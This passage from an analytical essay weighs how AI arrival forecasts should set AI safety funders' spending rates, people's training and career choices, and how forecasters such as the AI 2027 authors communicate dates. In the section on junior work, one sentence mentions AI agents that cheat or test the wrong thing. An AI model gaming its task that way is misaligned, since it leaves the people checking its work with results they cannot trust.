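where *d* is the ordinary discount rate and *h* is the chance that AI arrives that year. When both are small, this is close to *d* + *h*. The investment return doesn't appear in the formula because another year in the stock market makes the budget larger but each dollar of it less useful, and with logarithmic returns the two effects cancel.

The table sets *d* at 1%. Its last column assumes that returns diminish more slowly, so that each doubling of a year's spending achieves 23% more, and that investments grow by 8.5% a year.

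| Chance that AI arrives each year | Forecast that roughly implies it | Best yearly spending, logarithmic returns | Best yearly spending, slower-diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | AI never arrives | 1% | Nothing |
| 4% | Ord: 20% within five years | 5% | 4% |
| 15% | Greenblatt: 50% by March 2031 | 16% | 19% |
| 45% | AI Futures Project: 50% before 2028, the middle of its range | 46% | 57% |

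In the top right cell, waiting another year always beats spending, so the funder never gives anything away. This is the argument for patience at its absurd extreme, and a modest chance of AI overturns it. The forecasts use different thresholds, and a constant yearly chance fits Ord's long tail badly. Still, of two funders with the same money and the same view of returns, one could reasonably spend ten times as fast as the other because their timelines differ.

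### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer built a more detailed model in which a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder divides its spending between research and influence. Research covers the knowledge, skilled people and safe models that would help if the safety community fully controlled the AI. Influence is how much control the community actually has over AI development, whether through personal contacts or laws.

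The model tracks three stocks: money (*M*, in millions of dollars), research (*R*) and influence (*I*). With the model's default guesses filled in, they change each year as follows, where *x*<sub>R</sub> and *x*<sub>I</sub> are the amounts spent on research and influence:

*M*′ = *rM* − *x*<sub>R</sub> − *x*<sub>I</sub>

*R*′ = *x*<sub>R</sub><sup>0.3</sup> − 0.03*R*

*I*′ = *c* × *x*<sub>I</sub><sup>0.2</sup> × *I*<sup>0.3</sup> − 0.25*I*

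The growth rate of money, *r*, starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Because the exponents on spending are small, spending everything at once is wasteful. Ignoring depreciation, $100 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as $1 billion in one year.

Research keeps its value much longer than influence, which loses half its value in under three years because the companies that safety advocates know best may fall behind. Influence also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, so the factor *c* falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 by 2022 and eventually to 0.02.

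The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness, *S*:

*S* = (*γR*<sup>0.3</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*I*<sup>0.3</sup>)<sup>1/0.3</sup>

Here *γ* is the relative importance of research. Either stock can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If AI arrives at time *t*, the chance that it goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

*Q*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)</sup>)

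The constant *l* sets how steep the curve is, and *S*₀ sets its midpoint. A little more preparation helps most near the midpoint, as with the logistic success curve behind "playing to your outs".

The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e<sup>−0.02*t*</sup> d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AI arriving at time *t*. The last term is a 2% discount for other catastrophes that might make the work pointless. Users supply two points of their own forecast, such as a 50% chance by 2040 and 75% by 2060, and the program fits a distribution with a long tail of later dates.

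The model can also include a late warning, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. The funder learns exactly how far away AGI is and rushes to spend part of the remaining money. If the funder can spend 10% of it over six months, *U* is 36% higher than with no warning, and if it can spend 20% over a year, *U* is 56% higher. These two figures are unreliable because late spending has smaller exponents than early spending, so how the two kinds of spending compare depends on the unit of money. At $800 million a year, late research spending looks much less productive than early spending if money is measured in millions, and slightly more productive if it is measured in billions. The main results leave out the warning, which fits Ord's view that the date probably won't become clear in time.

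### From 5% to 35% a year

The next table gives the best average annual spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of the fund. The figure in brackets is how much higher *U* is than if the funder spent 4% a year indefinitely. The three levels of difficulty correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
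|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

The bottom row has ranges because Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure for those cases. They also describe the gain in the middle cell as about 30%, but their table of gains has 14.9%.

By their estimate, funders were then spending at most 3% a year. Every rate in the table is higher than that, but the loss from spending too slowly varies widely. If the problem is hard and the median forecast for AGI is around 2050, a funder who spends 4% a year loses almost nothing. If the median is 2030 and the problem is easy or moderately hard, the same funder loses more than a quarter of the achievable value.

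A harder safety problem calls for faster spending if the median AI timeline is 2030, probably because there is no time to save up, but slower spending if the median is later. A small fund can make little difference to a hard problem, so when there is time, it does better to grow until it can pay for a large improvement.

These results depend on about 40 inputs. Cook says that each guess got at least five minutes' thought, and some got no more. One input, the effective altruism movement's wealth, was out of date within weeks of publication. The pair had put it at $32.3 billion, but more than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX then collapsed. Without his fortune, the movement's growth since 2015 falls from roughly 20% a year to about 6%. In the model, slower growth and a smaller fund each lower the best spending rate, although slower growth alone still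 leaves it above what funders were actually spending.

Cook soon added a version of the model in which nearly all the inputs were uncertain. The best fixed rate was then only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The simulation used few samples and allowed some spending after a late warning, which lowers the best rate before the warning. Even so, the 35% figure depends on being sure of several pessimistic guesses at once, and few funders are that sure.

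### Why Dickens's model stays at 5%

A year earlier, Michael Dickens had reached lower numbers with a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021). In his model, AGI is safe if people have done enough research by the time it arrives and kills everyone if they haven't, but nobody knows how much research is enough. Once a decade, the funder decides how much to spend and invests the rest.

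If the median arrival date is ten years away, the model's recommended spending rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that if AGI still hasn't come. For a median of 2050, the rate peaks at 3%. For a median 100 years away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Like Cook and Corlouer, Dickens concludes that funders should spend faster if timelines are shorter, but Dickens's highest rate is a seventh of theirs.

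Much of the gap comes from how unspent money is valued. Cook and Corlouer treat it as worthless once AGI arrives. In Dickens's model, a funder who survives gets value equal to the logarithm of whatever is left. In an earlier draft without this feature, the funder spent far more each decade and, under some conditions, emptied the fund. Dickens thought that draft made the question trivial, because a funder who can buy only one thing should obviously buy a lot of it. But the logarithm puts too much value on saving. Taken literally, it makes surviving with an empty fund infinitely bad, and so worse than extinction.

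The models also differ on how fast money turns into research. Dickens assumes that any amount can become research instantly, so a funder who waits can catch up later. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a rushed year is very inefficient and influence gets more expensive, so waiting does lasting damage. Arithmetic explains a smaller part of the gap. Dickens divides a decade's spending by ten, so spending half the fund in a decade counts as 5% a year, but a fund that isn't growing has to spend 6.7% of what remains each year to halve in that time.

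Cook and Corlouer are closer to the truth about research, which takes years to organise however much money is available. Dickens is closer to the truth about leftover money when the donor also cares about other causes, because money not spent on AI safety could go to malaria nets today. A foundation that has already set aside a fixed sum for AI safety has less reason to hold any of it back, except to pay for safety work after AI arrives or for AI systems that do the research.

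Both models treat all funders as a single funder. That is a tolerable simplification for an organisation that provides more than half of the field's money, but a small donor shouldn't copy the field's ideal spending rate. Giving away $50,000 doesn't noticeably change the returns to anyone else's money, so the donor should give all of it now if the field is spending too slowly and save all of it if the field is spending too fast.

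### Coefficient Giving's sixfold increase

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has begun giving money much faster. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Whether this is fast by the models' standards depends on the size of the fund. A billion dollars is 35% of a $2.9 billion fund but 5% of a $20 billion one. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of the organisation's $17.8 billion, or about $3 billion, was for AI. On that figure, the 2026 rate would be about a third, near the top of their range. The true rate is probably lower, because both the total and the share for AI may have grown a good deal since then.

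Coefficient Giving's first reason for the increase is shorter timelines. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking cites rapid capabilities progress, AI agents that write code, AI companies' revenue growth, and personal experience with the models. The other main reason is that many new donors may be coming. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years, and a larger field will be able to use the new donations well.

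This second reason doesn't depend on AI arriving early. Suppose the field spends $2 billion a year now and will spend $6 billion a year from 2028. With logarithmic returns, a dollar spent now does three times as much good as one spent in 2028, while a dollar invested for two years at 8.5% grows by only 18%. So even a funder who expects AI in 2045 should spend faster if they believe the field will soon have much more money.

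Individual grants have grown too. Most of the organisation's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to scale up rigorous alignment research. A grant of that size lets the recipient hire people who want several years of security, but it commits a lot of money to one group before anyone has seen its results.

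Coefficient Giving also responds to timelines more directly, through a separate team that plans for early arrival. Claire Zabel, who previously ran the organisation's work on building up the field, launched the team in 2025. The staff profile *Claire Zabel* describes the team's job as finding and carrying out new initiatives that would be especially helpful if transformative AI came soon. A separate team is a sensible hedge because it will keep looking for urgent projects even after a quiet year. Staff who compare urgent and slow projects grant by grant may instead keep choosing whichever matches the latest forecast.

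Taylor and MacAskill's finding that funders may have the most leverage around 2035 is a reason not to spend everything on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early. But a funder can act on it without spending more slowly, by funding organisations now that will still be useful then.

### Too few people to give the money away

The models assume that a funder can spend as much as it likes, but Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. Somebody has to find each project, judge it and, increasingly, persuade a founder to start it. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged in 2022 that funders seemed short of people to vet projects and of promising projects that could absorb large sums.

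If grantmakers are the bottleneck, the returns to money may diminish more slowly than in the models. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its staff and increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The team estimates that its impact per dollar stayed about the same. Under Cook and Corlouer's formula for research, spending 3.5 times as much should have produced only about 46% more research. The team was judging its own grants, and it may have started from an unusually low level. But if the estimate is even partly right, the best spending rate is higher than the model's default, because the best rate in the model rises when returns diminish more slowly.

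The organisation has responded by cutting steps. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The organisation approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Short timelines alone are a weak argument for this kind of speed. If AI has a 15% chance of arriving each year, a three-month delay reduces a project's chance of finishing in time by only about 4%. Most three-month investigations probably improve a large grant by more than that. At 45% a year, the reduction is 14%, and the delay is harder to justify.

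The shortage of staff is a better argument for investigating grants quickly. Suppose a grantmaker can investigate 20 grants a year carefully or 40 quickly. The quick method does more good if the average quick grant achieves more than half as much as the average careful one. Renewals for well-known groups should easily meet that condition. Grants to new organisations are less likely to, because some of them will do harm, for example by supporting work that speeds up AI or by discrediting a cause with an incompetent campaign. A funder could use the quick method for renewals and the careful one for grants that might backfire.

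More money can also bid up the price of the same work. If ten organisations compete for the same 50 experienced researchers, doubling their budgets will mostly raise salaries. Higher pay may still attract people from AI companies, but training more researchers takes time. Cook and Corlouer suggest extending their model so that this year's returns depend on how much funders spent last year. That would favour increasing spending steadily over a sudden jump.

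When people are scarcer than money, funders also need to consider how many of them should recruit and train others. Cook and Corlouer also modeled a funder who saves up skills, trust and people as well as money. With a 2030 median for AGI, the best strategy in this model was to use 5–10% of this capacity each year on work with immediate benefits. With later medians, it was to use no more than about 3%. But they assumed that capacity would grow by 40% a year at first and that AGI had almost no chance of arriving in the first few years. Someone with a 2030 median in December 2026 has less than half as long as someone who had the same median in 2022, and should shift more people to direct work.

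### Wealth from AI company shares

Much of the money that funders are preparing for can't be spent yet. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. If a twentieth of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, that would be $5.6 billion, about three times what the field's main funders expected to give in 2026.

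The pledges are voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and their value depends on the share price. Anthropic's shares will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly, when there is least time to use the money, and could lose much of their value if progress stalls. Donors who want to fund safety work if progress is slow should therefore sell some of their shares early. A charity that hires staff counting on money from unsold shares is taking the same risk as those that relied on FTX.

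Donors may also be reluctant to fund campaigns that would hurt the company their wealth comes from. If Anthropic shareholders end up paying for most technical research, funders without such ties could do more good by supporting advocates of a pause or strict regulation.

Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Advisers would then need time to find projects, and the projects would need time to hire, so little of this money is likely to produce results before 2028. For someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, that is too late to help much. Funders with cash should therefore pay for most of the preparation for early arrival now, even if that leaves them with much less for the 2030s, when the new donors could take over. They should still keep enough in reserve to fund their most important grantees for a year or two if the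 new money doesn't come.

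## Training and career choices

People can't save working hours for later as funders can save money, but they can use some of them for training that makes the rest more valuable. They can often do useful work while they learn, although Levin assumed that a master's student would achieve nothing while studying.

### How soon each option starts to help

| Option | Time until useful work starts | What it adds |
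|---|---|---|
| Donating or campaigning alongside a present job | Days | Little training |
| Applying for jobs directly | About three months, if it goes well | Experience |
| Fellowship or residency | Often several months, including the application | Mentors, and work to show employers |
| Master's degree | About two years | A credential and some knowledge |
| Doctorate | One to three years | Practice at leading research |
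| Rising to a senior government post | About ten years | Possibly a great deal of influence |

The three-month figure comes from Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that narrowed its focus to AGI in 2025. In a May 2026 interview for the organisation, he recommends that newcomers take a crash course in the main problems, then choose a broad kind of work, such as policy, operations or research. They should ask people at the organisations they like what would make them strong candidates in three months, apply widely, and use spare time to make something they can show employers. Those who get no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, or help from their current job.

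*How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes someone who expected the switch to take years but had a policy job three months after leaving software. But Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, reports several months of mostly unsuccessful applications in AI safety. Todd admits that many of these jobs are very competitive but gives no success rate, so three months is probably faster than average.

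Waiting for a programme to start can delay people more than learning the skills does. Most structured programmes take applications once or twice a year, and many had closed their winter rounds by October, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). MATS (2026), which trains AI safety researchers, opened applications in late August for a new residency starting in early 2027. The next round opens in March. If the gap between applications opening and the residency starting is the same, an experienced researcher who starts preparing in December 2026 would begin around August 2027, well into the year in which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. Some routes avoid this wait. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page describes a four-month research fellowship that reviews applications all year and accepts people with any level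 of experience. Over 80% of the fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers.

### Why a graduate and an official should plan for different dates

Todd plans around three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030, or even 2028. In the middle one, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, today's methods reach their limits and progress stalls, potentially for several decades.

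Todd thinks young people should usually plan for AGI arriving somewhat later than in the fastest scenario, while established people, whose abilities won't grow much more, can concentrate on the fastest one. He sees the appeal of acting as if the fastest scenario were true, since the world would be least prepared for it. But if AGI arrives in 2029, a student who has just started college might not have graduated by then. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate.

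Impact depends on ability multiplied by leverage, so the best year to aim for is when ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage falls. Todd puts it, less precisely, at the point where rising ability crosses falling leverage. Under Levin's multipliers, work before 2029 is three times as valuable as work in 2029–36. The middles of those periods are about five years apart, so, leaving aside how likely each date is, ability has to grow by about 25% a year to make up for the lost leverage. Tenfold growth over ten years is 26% a year, which is barely enough, while hundredfold growth over the same period is 58% a year. An official whose influence grows by 5% a year should clearly aim early.

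But most graduates who join a government never get that much influence. If one in five becomes ten times as effective and the rest only twice as effective, the average gain is 3.6 times, or 14% a year. On those numbers, even the graduate should aim to contribute early if they have something useful to offer now.

### Sprint or stay in school

In 2026, a first-year university student used invented numbers to compare leaving university for intensive full-time work on technical safety research with staying to build better foundations.

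| | Impact if AI comes early | Impact if it comes later | Expected impact at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Stay | 0 | 50 | 25 |

If *p* is the chance of early arrival, sprinting is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and staying is worth 50(1 − *p*). The two are equal when 5*p* = 48(1 − *p*), so *p* = 48 ÷ 53, or about 91%. Even at 80%, staying is worth 10 and sprinting only 4.4.

Nearly all of this comes from the 50, which assumes that studying makes the student 25 times as useful as sprinting would if AI comes later. The 2 also looks low. Someone who starts work immediately should normally achieve more if AI gives them extra years, unless they run out of money or stop learning. Smaller values for staying move the flip point a long way, and so does Levin's threefold leverage for early work:

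| Impact of staying if AI comes later | Chance of early arrival at which sprinting wins | The same, with three times the leverage for early work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 76% |
| 20 | 78% | 55% |
| 10 | 62% | 35% |
| 5 | 38% | 17% |

Greenblatt's median date is shortly after a student who started in 2026 would graduate, so the odds of AI arriving before graduation are about even. With the extra leverage, staying has to be worth at least 17 units, or 8.5 times what the sprinter would achieve if AI came later. Lectures alone are unlikely to be worth that much, but a degree that opens an otherwise closed career might be.

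### When a doctorate takes too long

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, started from a Metaculus forecast that gave a 9% chance that AGI, by the question's definition, already existed and a 41% chance that it was more than six years away. If work after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay leaves 41 ÷ 91, or 45%, of a career's value, so training that more than doubles someone's impact is worth the delay. This calculation understates the loss from delay, because if AGI came in the eighth year, the student would have only two years of work left, not a whole career.

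Lawsen's better argument is that a doctorate isn't six years of delay. A doctoral student is more like a junior researcher than a pupil, and some publish important work in their second year. People who take a job instead also spend their first years learning. And if a career requires the degree, someone who skips it ends up on a different path rather than further along the same one.

How well this argument works depends on how much useful research the student does. Suppose AI has the same chance of arriving every year, *q* is the chance that it hasn't arrived by the end of the doctorate, and the student does a fraction *s* of the useful work they would have done in a job. The doctorate is worth doing if it makes them more than *s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *q* times as effective afterwards as they would otherwise have been. For a five-year doctorate, using the same yearly chances as for funders, the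 required gains are:

| Yearly chance that AI arrives | No useful work while studying | Half as much as in a job | 80% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (roughly Ord) | 1.23 times | 1.11 times | 1.05 times |
| 15% (roughly Greenblatt) | 2.25 times | 1.63 times | 1.25 times |
| 45% (roughly the AI Futures Project) | 20 times | 10 times | 4.8 times |

If Ord's forecast is right, Lawsen is right that personal fit matters far more than timelines. If Greenblatt's is right, a doctorate can still make sense if the research is useful from the start. If the AI Futures Project's is right, hardly any doctorate makes sense. Extra leverage for early work would raise every figure in the table.

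American doctorates often begin with a year or two of classes, which pushes a student towards the first column. A thesis unrelated to safety does the same, however many papers it produces. A degree that someone needs only for a later job is an even worse bet, because the job has to exist when they finish. Woodruff's *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) reports a survey of young mathematicians. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% of respondents to that survey expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

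One commenter told Lawsen that the argument understated the urgency, because the field's growth could make a year of work now worth three to ten times as much as a year a decade later. Lawsen replied that experienced research leaders may become more valuable as the field grows, because newcomers need direction.

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, recommends a doctorate mainly as training for research leads, who decide which ideas to pursue and what to do when results come in. Testing one idea can take six months, but a good supervisor can often tell in a weekly meeting whether it is promising, so a student learns much faster than someone working alone. Junior staff in companies mostly carry out other people's ideas. Gleave and colleagues don't recommend a doctorate for most roles. They think becoming a research lead takes about five years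 by any route, which makes that path unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years.

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German programme, is much more pessimistic about the same training. It argues that students work for months before getting feedback on whether a project succeeded, that most papers have no impact, and that academics lack the computing power and model access that companies have. The heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. Both sides agree that much depends on the supervisor, so talking to a lab's current students will probably teach an applicant more than reading another timelines forecast.

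Applying to PhDs also takes time. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* pointed out in 2024 that applicants wait almost a year to start, and that missing one round delays them by another year. Someone who misses this winter's deadlines couldn't start until September 2028.

MATS now offers people with a substantial body of work a two-year staff research post as an alternative to a doctorate. It asks applicants to explain why they prefer the post, but doesn't require peer-reviewed papers or experience in AI safety. The whole residency takes at most 30 people a year. Strong software engineers may need neither a doctorate nor a residency, and *AI safety technical research* by 80,000 Hours suggests they apply for research jobs straight away, even without a background in machine learning.

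### Junior work that AI already does

Junior researchers used to spend much of their time writing code and running experiments others had designed. AI agents now do much of both, and the TasteVal results suggest that they can also design some experiments well.

Hiring has begun to reflect this, at least at one company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before, though that doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior jobs at a fast-growing company. Hiring managers there also care more than they used to about autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise and implementation. Few employers use AI as heavily as Anthropic, where by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

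Anthropic (2026) is recruiting on the same basis for a residency of six weeks to six months. It wants professors, technical founders and senior engineers, with or without machine learning experience, because choosing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing are increasingly the skills that matter most. Residents earn the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Fellows get $3,850 a week (Built In, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*), or about $200,000 a year.

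Todd expects partial automation to make the remaining human skills more valuable for a while. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, which helps explain why AI hasn't put them out of work. He favours skills that are hard to automate fully, that make AI more useful, that produce something people want much more of, and that others can't learn quickly. Reviewing AI-written code meets several of these conditions, since engineers now say it is their bottleneck. Judging whether a safety research result matters also meets several of them, and the TASTE test suggests AI is still weaker than people at that kind of judgement.

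Gleave and colleagues argue that people develop good judgement by trying many ideas and seeing which fail. Junior researchers who let an AI agent do all of this may never develop it. But those who write down a prediction before each experiment and check it afterwards could get a year's worth of practice in a month. They still benefit from learning enough programming to notice when the agent has cheated or tested the wrong thing.

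Plenty of useful work isn't research. Todd says that organisations his team surveyed often named operations as their biggest shortage, and he considers communications another shortage. An accountant or office manager who knows how to run an organisation may be more useful in 2027 than a beginner in interpretability.

### Choices that are hard to undo

Lawsen observed that leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one, so starting keeps more options open than it seems. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* gives a first-hand account of how planning, before starting, to review the choice later made it easier to leave. A review date helps less if people change their minds only once advanced AI has arrived. Undergraduates have more to lose by leaving, because some work visas and most graduate programmes require a first degree. They can try a summer project first, and ask for a leave of absence rather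 than withdraw.

Todd doubts that people need to plan for work that will survive automation in 40 years, since by then there will probably have been a catastrophe or enormous wealth. This is a poor reason to spend one's savings now, because he also expects AI to increase inequality by making ownership of chips and robots matter more than being able to work, and in his slowest scenario people will need ordinary incomes for decades. Someone with a year's living costs saved can spend three unpaid months on applications and still have nine months to find another job, but someone with four months' costs saved would do better to apply in the evenings or look for a paid fellowship.

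Moving to another country is expensive, and a residence permit often depends on one employer or university. People who lack the right to work in countries with safety organisations may do better with a doctorate, which can provide several years of stable employment. Anthropic says most of its full-time research jobs require a move to San Francisco, but it allows some remote residencies, especially short ones. Its fellows can work remotely from Britain, the United States or Canada. A six-week remote placement is a cheap way for people to find out whether the work suits them before they move.

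## Saying in public that AI may come soon

People who change jobs because they expect AI soon also have to decide what to tell the public. They can name a year, publish a probability distribution, publish a detailed scenario, or discuss the danger without giving a date.

| What the speaker publishes | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| A single year | People remember it and feel some urgency | They dismiss the speaker if the year passes quietly |
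| A distribution | It is accurate, and a quiet year rarely refutes it | Few people can read one, and officials may pick the dates that suit them |
| A scenario | Readers can picture the danger, and reporters retell it | Readers mistake one possible story for a firm prediction |
| The risk alone | The warning never expires | Nobody can tell whether to act this year or in 20 years |

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects examples of the last approach. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10% to 20%. Hinton adds that any such number is a wild guess. An official who hears one of these estimates still doesn't know whether to draft emergency rules or appoint a commission.

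### The date in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to warn people with a scenario. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that they were aiming for predictive accuracy and weren't recommending the events they described. In September 2025, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that part of the motivation was also to wake up the world to what AI companies were openly trying to build.

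The group thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later. According to AI Futures Project records, Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Co-author Scott Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and treated the story as roughly 80th percentile for speed.

They weren't always so careful. In a New York Times article that The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo predicted that AI would be better than people at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". Anyone who read only that interview, or only the title *AI 2027*, would reasonably have thought that 2027 was the forecast. Kokotajlo has since said that *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, another title he considered, would have been better.

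The group's writing method also made the scenario's timeline fast. Max Harms explains in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the group repeatedly asked what was most likely to happen next, which leaves out wars, scandals and other surprises. Such events can slow AI down more than lucky breaks can speed it up.

Suppose the path to superintelligence has five stages, each with a 70% chance of finishing on time and a 30% chance of taking an extra year. The most likely single story is that all five finish on time, but the chance of that is only 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 17%. So there is an 83% chance that superintelligence arrives at least a year later than in that story. Harms predicted in April 2025 that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished the group had warned readers more visibly.

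### How the press and officials took it

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and members of the group gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Probability distributions for AI timelines have not drawn that much attention. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. But the New York Times ran Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", which conveys no uncertainty about the date or the outcome.

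Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told the New York Times that the AI 2027 forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called it a work of fiction that relied on vivid detail where it should have given evidence. He supposed that the darker ending needed eight things to happen, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and multiplied these to get about 4 in 100 billion.

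That number depends almost entirely on the invented 5%. If each probability were 70%, the product would be about 6%. Either figure is also the chance of only one story, and AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. But Marcus was right that adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely, and a scenario's readers need to keep both effects in mind.

During 2025 the forecasts moved later. Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2029 by August and to December 2030 by January 2026. One reason was a METR experiment in which AI assistants slowed experienced programmers down, though the programmers thought they were working faster. Press coverage made the change look much larger than it was. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint from The Guardian, reported that the forecast for fully autonomous coding had moved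 from 2027 to the early 2030s and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The article compared the year the group had earlier considered most likely with the output of a new model, which then used Lifland's assumptions by default. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since publication, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the group as "backpedaling". But the group had contributed to the confusion. It conceded that it hadn't published its old medians very prominently, and it added a note about them to the scenario's foreword only in November 2025. Even the introduction to Rodriguez's sympathetic interview gives Kokotajlo's median at publication as 2027, a year too early.

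### How November 2026 changed the verdict

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. A preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. At that point, a fair critic could have said the scenario was somewhat too fast but much closer to reality than most people had expected.

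METR's November assessment of Anthropic then put one important measure five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. The January headlines about a delay now look premature, and the group's main expectation is again a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

That doesn't yet make the scenario right. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR measured only how much AI speeds up AI research. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI may automate this research, but think AI will still lack the data to master other fields. METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds about that. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the same assessment as strong evidence for shorter timelines and moderate evidence that automated research would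 keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

The group has therefore recovered some credibility before the year in its paper's title has begun. It could lose that credibility again in 2028, since it gives roughly even odds that AI still won't beat top experts at virtually everything by then.

### What a missed date costs

Ord warns in the Forethought essay that most people hear a named year as a deadline, and may complain that the prediction failed once that year has passed. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) makes this mistake in its headline by calling the predicted date a deadline.

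Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and another gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 0.95 ÷ 0.50, or about 2 to 1. If it does, the evidence favours the first by 10 to 1. Listeners who treat 2027 as a deadline would ignore these odds and stop trusting the first forecaster altogether if AI hadn't arrived by the end of that year.

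Research on weather warnings gives some idea of how audiences respond to false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), volunteers decided whether to salt roads on cold nights. Slightly fewer false alarms made little difference, but volunteers who saw the probability of freezing alongside the advice followed it more often and made better decisions.

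These results suggest that false alarms do damage and that giving probabilities reduces it. Weather forecasts are only loosely comparable to AI forecasts, though. People see hundreds of weather forecasts and can learn how reliable they are, but they will see only a few famous AI forecasts, so a single wrong one might do more damage.

Companies take the same risk. Anthropic publicly predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put the chance of that at around 6%. He gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished the prediction were more precise.

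### How a warning could speed up a race

Marcus thinks stories about imminent AGI are speeding up the race they are meant to slow. If leaders believe that AI will soon determine which country dominates the world, they care more about being first. They also expect their rivals to think the same way, so both sides spend more and try to move faster. Each month of safety testing then seems riskier, because they could lose the lead.

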